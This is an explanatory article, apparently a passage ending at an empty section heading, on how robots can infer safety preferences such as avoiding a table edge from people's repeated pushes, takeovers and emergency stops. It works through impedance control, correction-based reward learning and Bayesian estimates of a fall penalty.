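# Inferring safety preferences from a person's repeated corrections of a robot

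## Why a correction carries information

People who work beside robots push them, steer them, take over their controls and switch them off. For a long time, roboticists mostly wanted robots to handle these interventions safely and then resume their work. More recent research uses the interventions as data. If a person keeps changing what a robot does, the changes are a clue to what the person wants, including things the person never thought to say. These clues matter most for safety, because people tend to step in before an accident happens, which leaves the robot with only the intervention to learn from.

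In a simple example, a small wheeled robot drives around a tabletop clearing away cups. Whenever it comes near the edge, a person sitting at the table nudges it inward by hand. The robot's designers told it to collect cups and not waste time, but nobody told it that falling off the table is bad, and it has never fallen because the person always stops it in time. After a dozen nudges, any onlooker could tell what the person is worried about. The robot has to infer the same thing from a log of forces and positions.

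### Yielding to a push and learning from it

The older approach treats the push as a disturbance. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe the options that control engineers had worked out. The robot can resist the push and hold to its path. It can go limp and let the person move it freely. Or it can do something in between, which is impedance control, a scheme that Neville Hogan proposed in 1985 and still the most common one for robots that touch people. Under impedance control the robot behaves as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. In simplified form the controller applies the force

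F = K(x_R − x) + B(v_R − v)

where x and v are the robot's actual position and velocity, x_R and v_R are the position and velocity its plan prescribes at that moment, K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and B the strength of the damper. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a steady push of 5 newtons moves the robot 5 centimetres off its path. When the hand lets go, the spring term pulls it the same 5 centimetres back. On the table, that means back to the edge, and the person has to nudge again.

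Returning to the original plan after a push is reasonable if the plan was right. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), a plain-language account of the research, explains the assumption: a robot with the correct objective should give way for safety and then return to its plan, since the push can only have been a disturbance. For example, someone reaching for the sugar might have bumped the robot by accident.

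In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues start from the opposite assumption. In their example, a robot arm holds a mug too high while carrying it from a cabinet to a table. The person knows the mug would break if it slipped from that height, so they push the arm down. The researchers argue that the need to push shows that the objective behind the robot's path was "not quite right", and that the push is evidence about the correct one. The robot should therefore look for an objective that explains the push and use it to plan the rest of the task.

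The learning robot of Bajcsy and colleagues also uses impedance control, and it yields to a person's hand just as softly as a robot that doesn't learn. But when the person lets go, the learning robot moves to a newly planned path instead of returning to the old one.

The argument assumes that the push is intentional, but an accidental bump from an elbow and a worried person's push can produce identical force readings. It also assumes that the robot has accurate information about its surroundings. In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot helping to take a computer apart fails to detect an obstacle because something blocks its camera, and a person who sees the collision coming gives it a brief push. The push provides information the robot lacked, but the robot's objective may have been sound. Similarly, if the robot's camera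 places the table edge ten centimetres further out than it is, an inward nudge may reflect the camera's error more than the person's values.

### What the robot is trying to infer

To learn from a nudge, the robot needs some way of writing down objectives. The usual way is plain arithmetic. A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through, or plans to pass through; here, a route across the table. A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory, such as its length, or how many centimetres of it run close to the edge. A weight says how much each feature counts for or against the trajectory, and the reward function adds up the weighted features into a score. (Many papers use a cost function, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

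Suppose there are two routes to a cup. One is 60 centimetres long and runs close to the edge for 40 centimetres. The other is 80 centimetres long and stays well away from the edge. The designers set a weight of −1 per centimetre of length and gave closeness to the edge no weight. The edge route scores −60 and the inner route −80, so the robot sets off along the edge. The person nudges it onto the inner route.

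The person made an effort to nudge the robot onto a route that scores 20 points lower under the designers' scoring. The robot can look for a scoring that better explains this behaviour. If a route loses w points for each centimetre near the edge, the edge route scores −60 − 40w and the inner one scores −80, so the nudge is an improvement whenever w is greater than 0.5.

This is a small case of inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) defines the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal for that function.

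A robot that infers the preference behind a correction can use it on later trips, while the corrected route is good for only one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Losey and colleagues give the example of a robot that, having learned from a correction to move closer to one table, also moves closer to a second. If a person instead pushes the robot away from a table's edge, memorising the new route teaches it about only one stretch of that edge, whereas learning a weight on closeness to edges gives it a reason to keep away from all four, and from those of the next table.

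The calculation also shows how little we can infer from a single nudge. The figure of 0.5 is only a lower bound, so weights of 0.6 and 600 would both explain the nudge. The person is also probably worried about a fall rather than closeness itself. A penalty is the negative reward attached to a particular outcome, such as a fall. If the person puts the chance of a fall on the edge route at one in a hundred, the nudge makes sense for any penalty above 2,000 points, since a hundredth of 2,000 is the 20 points that the robot loses by taking the longer route. On this scale, a penalty just above 2,000 would make a fall a nuisance, about as bad as 20 metres of extra driving. A penalty of two million would make it a catastrophe, and would explain the same nudge.

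### From demonstrations to nudges

Early inverse reinforcement learning used demonstrations rather than nudges: an expert performs the whole task well while the machine observes. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), had in mind tasks like driving, where a good driver balances many considerations but would struggle to write down the exact trade-offs. They assumed that the expert's reward function is a weighted sum of known features, and most work on corrections has kept that assumption.

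Demonstrations are hard to give on a robot arm with many joints, because the person has to position the entire arm correctly at every instant. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) use coactive learning, which demands much less of the user. The robot proposes a trajectory, and the user supplies one that is slightly better, though it may still be far from ideal. They compare this with web search, where most people can say which of two results is more useful even though few could name the best page for a query. In one example, the robot plans to carry a knife close to a flower, and the user takes hold of the arm and moves a single point of the path away. The robot then adjusts its weights and proposes a new trajectory.

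One feature in their set-up distinguishes an object that grazes the table's edge from one that goes up and over it, by how abruptly its height above the surface below changes. Someone had therefore considered edges in advance, and without such a feature the robot could not have learned about them from any number of corrections. They also do not assume that users can rate a trajectory numerically. The user's improvement implies only that one path is better than another, which makes it hard to infer how bad a fall would be.

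In coactive learning, a correction takes effect in the robot's next proposal. Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot learn during the task. When it senses a force mid-motion, it shifts its weights towards the features of the path the person seems to want and replans the rest of the motion. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) treats several pushes as connected, whereas earlier methods took them one at a time. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds the case in which the person rearranges the scene without touching the robot, for example by sliding the cup inward on the table.

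The older view persists in some of the most modern robots. Song, Liang and Zheng (2026), in *TATIC*, point out that vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movement, rarely take force as an input. Often a low-level controller handles physical contact by yielding to it, and the robot makes no further use of it. Such a robot might follow the instruction "stay away from the edge" quite well and still learn nothing from a dozen nudges.

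### Nudges, takeovers and stops

A person at the table has other ways to intervene, and they do not all carry the same information.

A person correcting a robot by hand, joystick or steering wheel chooses how its motion changes, so the correction shows a better direction. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every intervention as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed them, and the information comes from that choice. Someone who nudged the robot inward could instead have nudged it harder, along the edge, or outward. The meaning of a push can still be unclear. Song and colleagues sort brief pushes into five types: go this way, keep a wider safety margin, slow down, stop, and switch to the other target. A nudge away from the edge could mean that the person wants more margin or just wants the other cup cleared first.

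A correction can improve the robot's motion without making it the best one possible. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, divide an intervention into the robot's behaviour beforehand, the moment the person steps in, and the corrected motion that follows. They compare the corrected motion only with what the robot was about to do, because the correction may be just an acceptable recovery. Someone who catches the robot two centimetres from the edge will push it inward without planning the path. The resulting path is better than falling, but nobody would have chosen it from the start.

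In a takeover, the person takes full control for a while and then hands it back. At the table, this might mean picking up a joystick, backing the robot away from the edge, driving it round to the cup and letting go. *OopsieRecover* (2026) treats the few steps before the takeover as evidence of the behaviour that was going wrong, and the stretch under human control as a preferred way to continue from there. Unlike a nudge, a takeover gives the robot an example of a complete recovery. It also marks the point at which the person evidently thought the trouble was over, since that is when they handed back control. It does not demonstrate the whole task, because every takeover begins from a bad position.

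An emergency stop is much blunter because it halts the robot without showing a better action. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the machinery standard IEC 60204-1 generally requires emergency stops to be category 0, which cuts the power at once, or category 1, which brakes the machine under control and then cuts the power. Neither lets the person indicate a direction. Jeon and colleagues analyse the stop as a choice between two trajectories, one in which the robot carries on as planned and one in which it stays where it is for the remaining time. Pressing the button shows that the person prefers the second.

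Jeon and colleagues go further, arguing that when someone hits the off switch in a panic, the robot should conclude that its next move would have earned "a tragically low reward". The comparison alone does not show this, because staying put need only be slightly better than carrying on. But the person who pressed the button also gave up having the rest of the cups cleared, so the expected harm must have outweighed the value of finishing the job. Jeon and colleagues add that the choice of intervention is evidence too. A person who could have nudged the robot but hit the stop button instead presumably thought a nudge was not enough, though someone in a panic may hit whatever is nearest.

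Robots can learn from the mere fact that somebody intervened. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, worked with a sidewalk robot whose human monitor switched off its autonomy whenever it did something undesirable. They trained a neural network to predict which actions would lead to a disengagement, so that the robot could choose others. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, objects that giving every intervention the same penalty discards information about how the person corrected the robot and what the person wanted. Such a penalty would treat a nudge away from the edge of the table the same as a nudge off somebody's newspaper.

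A pattern of small corrections can reveal that a person thinks one outcome would be very bad. Intervening takes effort, so whether people step in or let the robot continue depends partly on what they think is at stake. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. Most people would be quicker to step in if the jar were glass than if it were plastic.

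The second question is how far to trust what the robot infers. The person may react late or misjudge the danger, the robot may have no feature that corresponds to the edge, and quite different values could produce the same dozen nudges. Abbeel and Ng accepted in 2004 that their method might never recover the expert's reward function, and aimed instead for performance close to the expert's. That aim is reasonable while the robot stays on tables like the one where it learned, but less reassuring when the table has a different edge and nobody is sitting beside it to correct the robot.

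## From one push to a changed objective

Bajcsy and colleagues introduced the standard way to turn a push into new weights while the robot is still moving. Losey and colleagues later derived it more fully and ran more tests. The formula is one line of arithmetic, simple enough to work by hand for the tabletop robot. But deriving it requires several assumptions, some of which limit what the robot can learn about danger.

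### A quantity only the person knows

The person at the table has some set of weights in mind, written θ. The robot can measure its own position and speed but has no sensor for θ, so the method treats θ as a hidden part of the situation and each push as indirect evidence about it. Engineers call a problem with this structure a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The reward at each moment is

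r = θ · φ − λ‖u_h‖²

where θ · φ is the usual weighted sum of the features φ, u_h is the push, and λ is a positive number. The second term counts human effort as a cost, so the robot can't earn a good score by leaving the steering to the person.

The robot also needs a model of how likely a given push is under different values of θ. Bajcsy and colleagues use the noisily rational model, which assumes that people choose better options more often, with a probability that rises exponentially with reward. Under this model, someone who gives edge closeness a negative weight is more likely to nudge the robot inward than someone who doesn't care about edges. The robot can learn from a push because of this difference. If pushes were random disturbances, a given push would be equally likely whatever the person wanted, and the robot could learn nothing from it.

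An exact solution to the POMDP would give the best possible response to every push. Computing one is infeasible for a seven-joint arm, because the state includes seven joint positions, seven joint speeds and the hidden weights, and the robot has to respond while the person's hand is still on the arm. Losey and colleagues point out that recent solvers could not find an exact solution within a second even for a toy problem with a four-number state.

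The robot therefore takes three shortcuts. First, it plans as though it will learn θ at the next moment, which lets it treat planning and estimation as separate problems. As a result, it never acts in order to find out what the person wants. For example, it won't slow down near the edge to see whether the person reaches out to correct it. Second, it keeps a single best guess for each weight and doesn't track how uncertain that guess is. *Including Uncertainty When Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) restores the uncertainty with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate and its margin of error together. Third, the robot compares whole trajectories, which takes far less computation than working out the value of every action in every state.

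Losey and colleagues checked some of this in a simulation of a point robot carrying a cup. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than it would have with the right objective. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for a slower, more complete one. The fast method did slightly worse, but the slower method also planned as though θ were about to become known, so the simulation can't show how much worse a robot does if it never seeks information.

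### From a force to a path

A push is a force at one instant, whereas the features describe a whole path. The method bridges the gap by working out which path the person would have preferred:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

Here ξ_r is the path the robot had planned, ξ_h is the path it infers the person wants, U_h is the push at the moment of contact and zero otherwise, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A couples each point to its neighbours. Suppose the path has five evenly spaced points between start and goal, and a push moves the middle one 15 centimetres inward. With the version of A that Losey and colleagues used, the five points move 5, 10, 15, 10 and 5 centimetres, and the start and goal stay where they are. Without the coupling, only the middle point would move, and the robot would infer that the person wants a path with a spike in it.

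The robot now has two paths and assumes that the person prefers the second. With one more approximation, which avoids adding up over every path the person might have intended, the probability of the intended path becomes roughly

exp[θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²]

where Φ is the total of each feature along a path. The robot looks for weights that put as much reward as possible between the two paths without moving far from its existing weights. For a single push, that means finding the θ that maximises

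θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α

The λ term has dropped out because it doesn't contain θ. Setting the slope to zero gives the update:

θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(intended) − Φ(planned))

A feature's weight goes up if the feature is higher on the intended path than on the planned one, and down if it is lower. The number α sets the size of the step. In the derivation, a larger α lets the weights move further from their starting values.

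The robot then plans a new path with the new weights and follows it under impedance control. Losey and colleagues had it replan from the start of the task, although replanning from its current position would have been quicker. If each new path began wherever the person had just pushed the arm, they would feel no resistance and couldn't tell whether the plan had changed.

Updating the weights helps even though the robot already has the bent path. In another simulation, a robot had to learn not to carry coffee over a laptop. One version adopted each bent path as its new plan, and after seven corrections it was still changing its route a little at a time. The version that updated its weights avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections.

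### Two pushes at the edge

Suppose the tabletop robot's edge closeness runs from 0 (well inside) to 1 (right at the edge), its starting weight is 0, and α = 0.5. The robot plans a route with a closeness of 0.8, and the person pushes it onto one with a closeness of 0.3. Closeness changes by −0.5, so the weight changes by α times that, from 0 to −0.25.

The robot replans with closeness now penalized, so the new route stays further in, at a closeness of 0.6. The person still doesn't like it and pushes the robot to 0.3 again. This push changes closeness by −0.3, so the weight changes by −0.15, to −0.40. If the next plan has a closeness of 0.3, the person doesn't push and the weight stays at −0.40.

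Each step is α times the change in the path's closeness, so the calculation doesn't include the fall. Two people who made the same two pushes would both produce −0.40, even if one thought a fall would scratch the robot and the other thought it would destroy the robot and injure a child under the table. A frightened person may well push harder, and a harder push bends the path further, so the weight can partly reflect that fear. But closeness can't drop below 0, so with α = 0.5, a push that starts from 0.8 can't change the weight by more than 0.40, however hard the person pushes.

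The robot also stops learning when the person stops pushing. The final weight is α times the total of all the changes, so it is only as large as needed to produce an acceptable route on this table. If a terrified person is satisfied after two pushes and a fussy person after ten similar ones, the robot learns a smaller weight from the terrified person.

This becomes a problem when the robot moves to another table. Suppose the edge route there has a closeness of 0.9 and the inner route 0.3. At a weight of −0.40, the inner route scores 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 better on closeness. If the length penalty for the detour is more than 0.24, the robot goes back to the edge. The first person might have accepted a penalty a thousand times as large, but never had to show it.

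Bajcsy and colleagues built the method to finish the current task the way the person wants with as little pushing as possible, and a weight that is just large enough is sufficient for that. They left open how and when a robot should apply what it has learned to new tasks. Estimating how bad a fall would be requires a different calculation that treats the pushes together as evidence about a single penalty.

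### The first user study

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint Kinova JACO2 arm with ten participants from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup and made one mistake in each task: it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or took it over a laptop. Each person tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used plain impedance control. The researchers chose the correct behaviour themselves, showed it to the participants beforehand, and asked them to get the robot to do it with as little intervention as possible.

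The learning robot needed less force and less time in contact on all three tasks, and its paths came closer to the desired ones. All of these differences were significant at p < 0.0001. After working with each robot, the participants rated it on a seven-point scale, where higher is better:

| | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
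| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Responses easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Responses unsurprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The differences in the last two rows were not significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push, the learning robot would "fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. People could see that the robot's behaviour had changed, but they could not always tell what it had learned.

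The study gives good evidence that learning from pushes works better than ignoring them, which was the question at the time. But it was an easy test of how well the robot works out what a push means. Each task had only one unknown weight, so the robot could hardly misread which feature the person cared about. The baseline also could not improve, so a robot that learned anything roughly right was likely to beat it.

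### When a push changes more than the person meant

Few people can push a seven-joint arm and change only one aspect of its motion. Someone who pulls the cup down towards the table will probably tilt it as well, and the update treats the tilt as intentional. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. The person then has to make more corrections to undo it.

The same thing can happen at the table. Suppose the robot has a second feature, closeness to the person's papers, also with a weight of 0. An inward nudge lowers edge closeness by 0.5 and raises paper closeness by 0.2. The update gives edge closeness a weight of −0.25 and paper closeness a weight of +0.10, so the robot now earns a reward for driving closer to the papers.

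A 2018 paper by Bajcsy, Dragan and two researchers at Rice University proposed a remedy. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) reproduces its abstract. The robot assumes that each push aims to change a single feature and updates only that feature's weight. Ideally, it would calculate how changing each weight alone would shift its best path, then pick the weight whose shift best matches the push. That takes too long during a task, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot can then simply update the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, the edge gets its −0.25 and the papers stay at 0.

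The first tests used simulated people. When the person corrected perfectly, the two methods behaved identically. A noisy person wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their own body as well. With this person, the robot that updated every weight needed correction in 5.24 timesteps on average, compared with 3.56 for the robot that updated one weight at a time.

The second user study repeated the comparison with twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, again on the JACO2 arm. This time the robot's objective had three features: path length, the cup's height above the table, and the cup's angle. Only the weight on height was wrong in one task, while the weights on both height and angle were wrong in the other. Every participant did both tasks with both methods, and the researchers explained beforehand how each method interpreted a push.

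When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time was clearly better. The learned weights were closer in direction to the correct ones (p < 0.0001), and the height and angle of the final path were closer to their targets. On both tasks, the robot also made fewer updates in the wrong direction. Participants rated this robot as better at changing what they meant to change (p = 0.031) and less likely to make changes they had to undo (p < 0.01). They did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it, and the study found no significant difference in how long or how hard they pushed.

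When only the height was wrong, updating one feature at a time protected the angle, which was already right, but left the height further from the target than updating everything did (p < 0.001). Losey and colleagues conclude that the method helps most when several features need correcting.

The table edge example looks more like the task where updating one feature per push did worse, since the person has one big worry and no other complaint. It probably did worse because the robot sometimes picks the wrong feature and then learns nothing from the push about the right one. At the table, a nudge might lower edge closeness from 0.5 to 0.3 while raising paper closeness from 0.1 to 0.5. Paper closeness changed more, so the robot raises its weight to +0.20 and leaves the edge weight at 0. Updating every feature would at least have moved the edge weight to −0.10.

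### Pushing too far

A person can also push in the right direction and still make the robot's estimate worse. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) models the weights as a system that changes over time and examines when each push brings them closer to the person's true values. A single weight gets closer only if its step goes in the right direction and is less than twice the remaining error. Suppose the correct edge weight is −0.30 and the robot has reached −0.25. Another push that lowers closeness by 0.5 takes the weight to −0.50, so the error grows from 0.05 to 0.20. In the paper's example, a person keeps over-correcting an arm near a pitcher, and the arm alternates between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it.

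Their solution is to train a neural network on simulated people who push imperfectly, before the robot works with anyone. The network learns to adjust the update steps so that a wider range of pushes leads to the right weights. Twelve participants then taught a seven-joint Franka arm three tasks with this method, with one-at-a-time updating, and with a method that ignores pushes its features can't explain. The new method had lower regret than either alternative, and participants spent less time correcting the robot. Some participants gave up on the older methods after a few corrections.

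The gain depends on the designers guessing roughly what people will want. The training covered the desired behaviour for two of the three tasks. In a simulated arm task where the designers guessed wrong, the method did no better than older methods. Mehta and colleagues also warn that too strong a correction could pull every push towards the preferences the designers expected, leaving the person unable to teach anything else. This could make table edges harder to teach if nobody thought of them when setting up the training.

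### What recent work keeps

The feature-difference update survives almost unchanged inside Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, which combines pushes with speech. A person might steer a car away from some traffic cones while saying "Stay far from the cones!" A language model works out which features the remark is about, how much each weight should change, and how confident it is. For each feature the update is

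θ_new = θ_old + [σ² / (Λσ² + 1)] ΔΦ + [1 / (Λσ² + 1)] m

where ΔΦ is the feature difference from the push, m is the change the language model proposes, σ² is the uncertainty about that proposal, and Λ is how firmly the robot holds its existing weight. When the remark is too vague to use, σ² is very large and the formula turns back into the old one, with 1/Λ in the place of α.

Speech can convey how severe a mistake would be, which a push can't. In the earlier example of the first nudge at the table, with Λ = 2 and ΔΦ = −0.5, the weight goes to −0.25 without a usable remark. If the person also shouts that a fall would be a disaster, and the language model proposes a change of −5 with σ² = 0.1, the new weight is about −4.2. But the −5 is the language model's guess, and Abi Nader and colleagues say that making such estimates reliable remains an open problem.

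In a simulated driving task with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with pushes alone and 0.08 with pushes and speech. Using the remark only to choose which features to update gave an error of 0.30, so the proposed size of the change mattered too. In these simulations, speech without the push term did about as well as the full method. Fifteen non-expert users at a steering wheel gave messier corrections. They used phrases like "move to the right lane", which match no feature, and one said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. For these users, combining pushes and speech gave a lower error than either alone. In the studies, recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark took roughly three to six seconds, so the person still has to keep the robot on the table by hand in the meantime.

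Wang and Fitzgerald still assume that the corrected path is better than the planned one, but they replace the weighted sum with small neural networks that score behaviour. Using 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm, they trained the networks and tested whether they could infer from the scores where the person wanted the object to go. On their measure of error, where 0 is perfect, comparing whole paths gave 1.70 for a weighted sum and 0.70 for a network. Comparing the two paths moment by moment gave 1.57 and 0.07. Adding up features over a whole path apparently loses much of the information in a correction. They have not yet used the learned scores to control a robot.

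Other researchers no longer rely on the push to show which feature the person meant. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* points out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. It proposes replaying the same robot motion while the person moves objects around, so that only the moved object can explain the change. In a test with a cup beside the laptop, no model could single out the laptop from movements of the robot, but one could when the laptop itself moved. The researchers generated these examples themselves, so it is still unknown how ordinary users would do. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken corrections to add or remove features, which matters when the robot has no feature for what is at stake.

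### What recent work replaces

Some recent systems learn from pushes without inferring an objective. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a person holds a handle on a moving arm and presses it gently towards the right motion. A small neural network learns to reproduce these adjustments and adds them to the commands from the robot's existing control program. After 50 episodes with corrections, the success rate rose from 40% to 100% at flipping books upright on a shelf, and from 20% to 70% at fitting a belt onto two pulleys.

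These tasks are delicate and depend on force, and it would be hard to write down features for them. Xu and colleagues got their best results by collecting all the corrections first and training once. When they updated the network every ten episodes, training became unstable and the final version failed every time. But the tabletop robot needs to change its behavior before it next approaches the edge. This kind of network also learns how to move in situations like those where people corrected it, and it has no separate weight on edges that could be reused at a different table.

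*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses the person's corrections more narrowly, to determine when the robot may depart from its usual behaviour and in which directions. The robot then finds the actual adjustment by trial and error, guided by a reward for completing the task, so it doesn't have to copy clumsy corrections. At the table, though, that reward is based on cups and time, and even a dozen nudges would not change it to account for falling.

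## How repeated steering comes to imply a large penalty

To estimate how bad a fall would be, the tabletop robot has to treat the penalty as unknown and compare how well different penalties explain what the person did. This comparison requires the full noisily rational model, including the options the person passed up.

### A choice from a set of options

Jeon and colleagues treat an intervention as a choice from a set of options, a view they call reward-rational choice. The reward function can't score a push or a button press directly, so this view also requires a grounding function, a rule that turns each option into a robot trajectory. For a push, the options are all the ways the person could have displaced the robot, and the grounding function is the path-bending step described earlier. Doing nothing is also an option, and it leads to the planned path.

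The probability that the person chooses option c is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the trajectory that c leads to, and the sum runs over every option c′. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If there are two options and one is better by 1 point, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip.

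Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for something good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by a certain average amount. Many patterns of choice would produce that average, but the exponential one has the highest entropy, so it makes the fewest further assumptions. A smaller average shortfall corresponds to a larger β.

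The options the person did not choose affect the result through the sum in the denominator. Jeon and colleagues tested this effect in a simulated grid with a goal and a patch of lava, where a simulated person could either correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so the person switched the robot off. A robot that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad than a robot that considered only the shutdown. But the extra inference was counterproductive when the simulated person chose at random between correcting the robot and switching it off.

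### What ten pushes rule out

Suppose the tabletop robot passes the edge ten times, and the person pushes it inward every time. The robot doesn't change its route between passes, so each pass carries the same risk. Each push takes effort e and lowers the chance of a fall by Δp. As with the single nudge earlier, a push is worthwhile when Δp × C is greater than e, where C is the penalty for a fall.

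With only two options, pushing and leaving the robot alone, the general formula shrinks to

P(push) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Δp·C − e)))

Let e = 1, Δp = 0.05 and β = 1. A push then breaks even at a penalty of 20. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to four possible penalties. After the pushes, the probability it assigns to each penalty is proportional to the likelihood, which is the probability of those pushes given that penalty.

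| Penalty C | Chance of a push on one pass | Likelihood of ten pushes in ten passes | Belief after one push | Belief after ten pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.000002 | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 18% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 36% | 45.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 36% | 54.5% |

A single push is weak evidence of a large penalty, because under this model someone who didn't mind a fall at all would still push about a quarter of the time, perhaps out of restlessness or by mistake. After ten pushes in a row, the robot can be almost certain that the penalty is larger than 20. But it has learned almost nothing about whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000, because a person with either penalty would push nearly every time.

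Repeated pushes add information only because people are noisy. If the person were perfectly rational, with β infinitely large, the robot could infer from the first push that the penalty is at least 20, and the other nine would add nothing. In the noisy model, each later push makes it less plausible that the earlier ones were mistakes.

More pushes raise the lower bound, but slowly. Suppose the robot rules out any penalty that makes the pushes less than a twentieth as likely as an enormous penalty would. It can then rule out penalties below about 41 after ten pushes, 90 after a hundred, and 136 after a thousand. Each tenfold increase adds only about 46 to the bound. To become 95% sure that the penalty is 1,000 rather than 100, starting from even odds, the robot would need more than 160 pushes without a miss. To be as sure that it is 10,000 rather than 1,000, again starting from even odds,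 it would need more than 10²¹.

This makes the average of the robot's beliefs a poor summary. With the four penalties in the table, the average after ten pushes is about 590. If the designers had included 10,000 as a fifth equally likely possibility, the average would have been about 3,900. The pushes make small penalties unlikely but don't limit how large the penalty could be, so the upper end of the range depends on which candidates the designers chose.

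### What would separate a nuisance from a catastrophe

Whether the penalty for a fall is 100 or 1,000 starts to matter when the robot faces smaller risks. Suppose a shortcut saves the equivalent of 2 units of effort and adds a 0.005 chance of a fall. If the penalty is 100, the shortcut adds an expected penalty of 0.5 and is worth taking. If it is 1,000, the added expected penalty is 5 and the robot should go the long way round.

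The person's behaviour at smaller risks would also reveal the difference. Suppose the robot passes a little further from the edge, where a push lowers the chance of a fall by only 0.005. A person with a penalty of 100 now has little reason to push and does so with a probability of about 0.38. A person with a penalty of 1,000 still pushes with a probability of about 0.98. Three pushes in a row at this distance are about 18 times as likely under the larger penalty as under the smaller, so three passes here can distinguish the two penalties better than a hundred passes right at the edge.

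A robot that keeps approaching the edge at the same distance therefore collects the wrong evidence for estimating the penalty. It learns most about the penalty when the person is close to indifferent between pushing and not pushing. For a very large penalty, that happens only at very small risks, where the robot would have to distinguish, say, a one in a thousand chance of a fall from a one in five thousand chance. Deliberately visiting a range of distances could also be dangerous if the robot doesn't yet know how bad a fall is.

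### Risk, effort and reliability

In the formula, the chance of a fall and the penalty appear only as a product. A penalty of 100 with Δp = 0.05 gives 5, as does a penalty of 10 with Δp = 0.5 or 1,000 with Δp = 0.005. The robot therefore can't tell from the pushes alone whether the person thinks a fall is likely and tolerable or unlikely and terrible. It has to get Δp from another source, and the value it needs is the person's own estimate, which may be badly wrong.

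The penalty is also measured relative to effort. With e = 1, a penalty of 100 means that a fall would be as bad as the effort of a hundred pushes. If the robot is heavy and each push takes three times as much effort, the break-even penalty rises from 20 to 60, and the same ten pushes are evidence of a worse outcome. If the person uses a joystick and a correction takes a tenth of the effort, the break-even penalty falls to 2. Making a robot easier to correct therefore makes each correction weaker evidence of a serious outcome.

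Pushes at a single risk also leave β ambiguous. At Δp = 0.05, a person with β = 1 and a penalty of 100 pushes 98% of the time. So does a more reliable person with β = 2 and a penalty of 60, and a much more erratic one with β = 0.1 and a penalty of 820. At Δp = 0.005, they push about 38%, 20% and 58% of the time respectively, so observations at several risks can also help distinguish them. Even without those observations, ten pushes in ten passes at Δp = 0.05 are strong evidence that the penalty is at least the break-even value of 20. Any smaller penalty makes a push less likely than not for every positive β, so the likelihood of ten pushes would be below 0.001.

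More data can't determine the overall scale, though. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, asks which basic principles lead to the exponential model and notes that none of the known derivations determines β. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices reveal only the product of β and the reward scale. In the table example, a person with β = 1, e = 1 and C = 100 behaves exactly like a person with β = 0.1, e = 10 and C = 1,000. Setting the effort of a push to 1 removes the ambiguity by convention, but a push that is trivial for one person may be painful for another, so the robot can't compare two people's penalties unless it knows how their efforts compare.

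A constant β is a simplification. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces it with a function whose value can vary by state. That seems realistic for the table, since people probably pay more attention when a robot is close to the edge. But if the person pushes more consistently near the edge, the robot now has two possible explanations. The stakes may be higher there, or the person may be choosing more carefully.

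### The same arithmetic in economics

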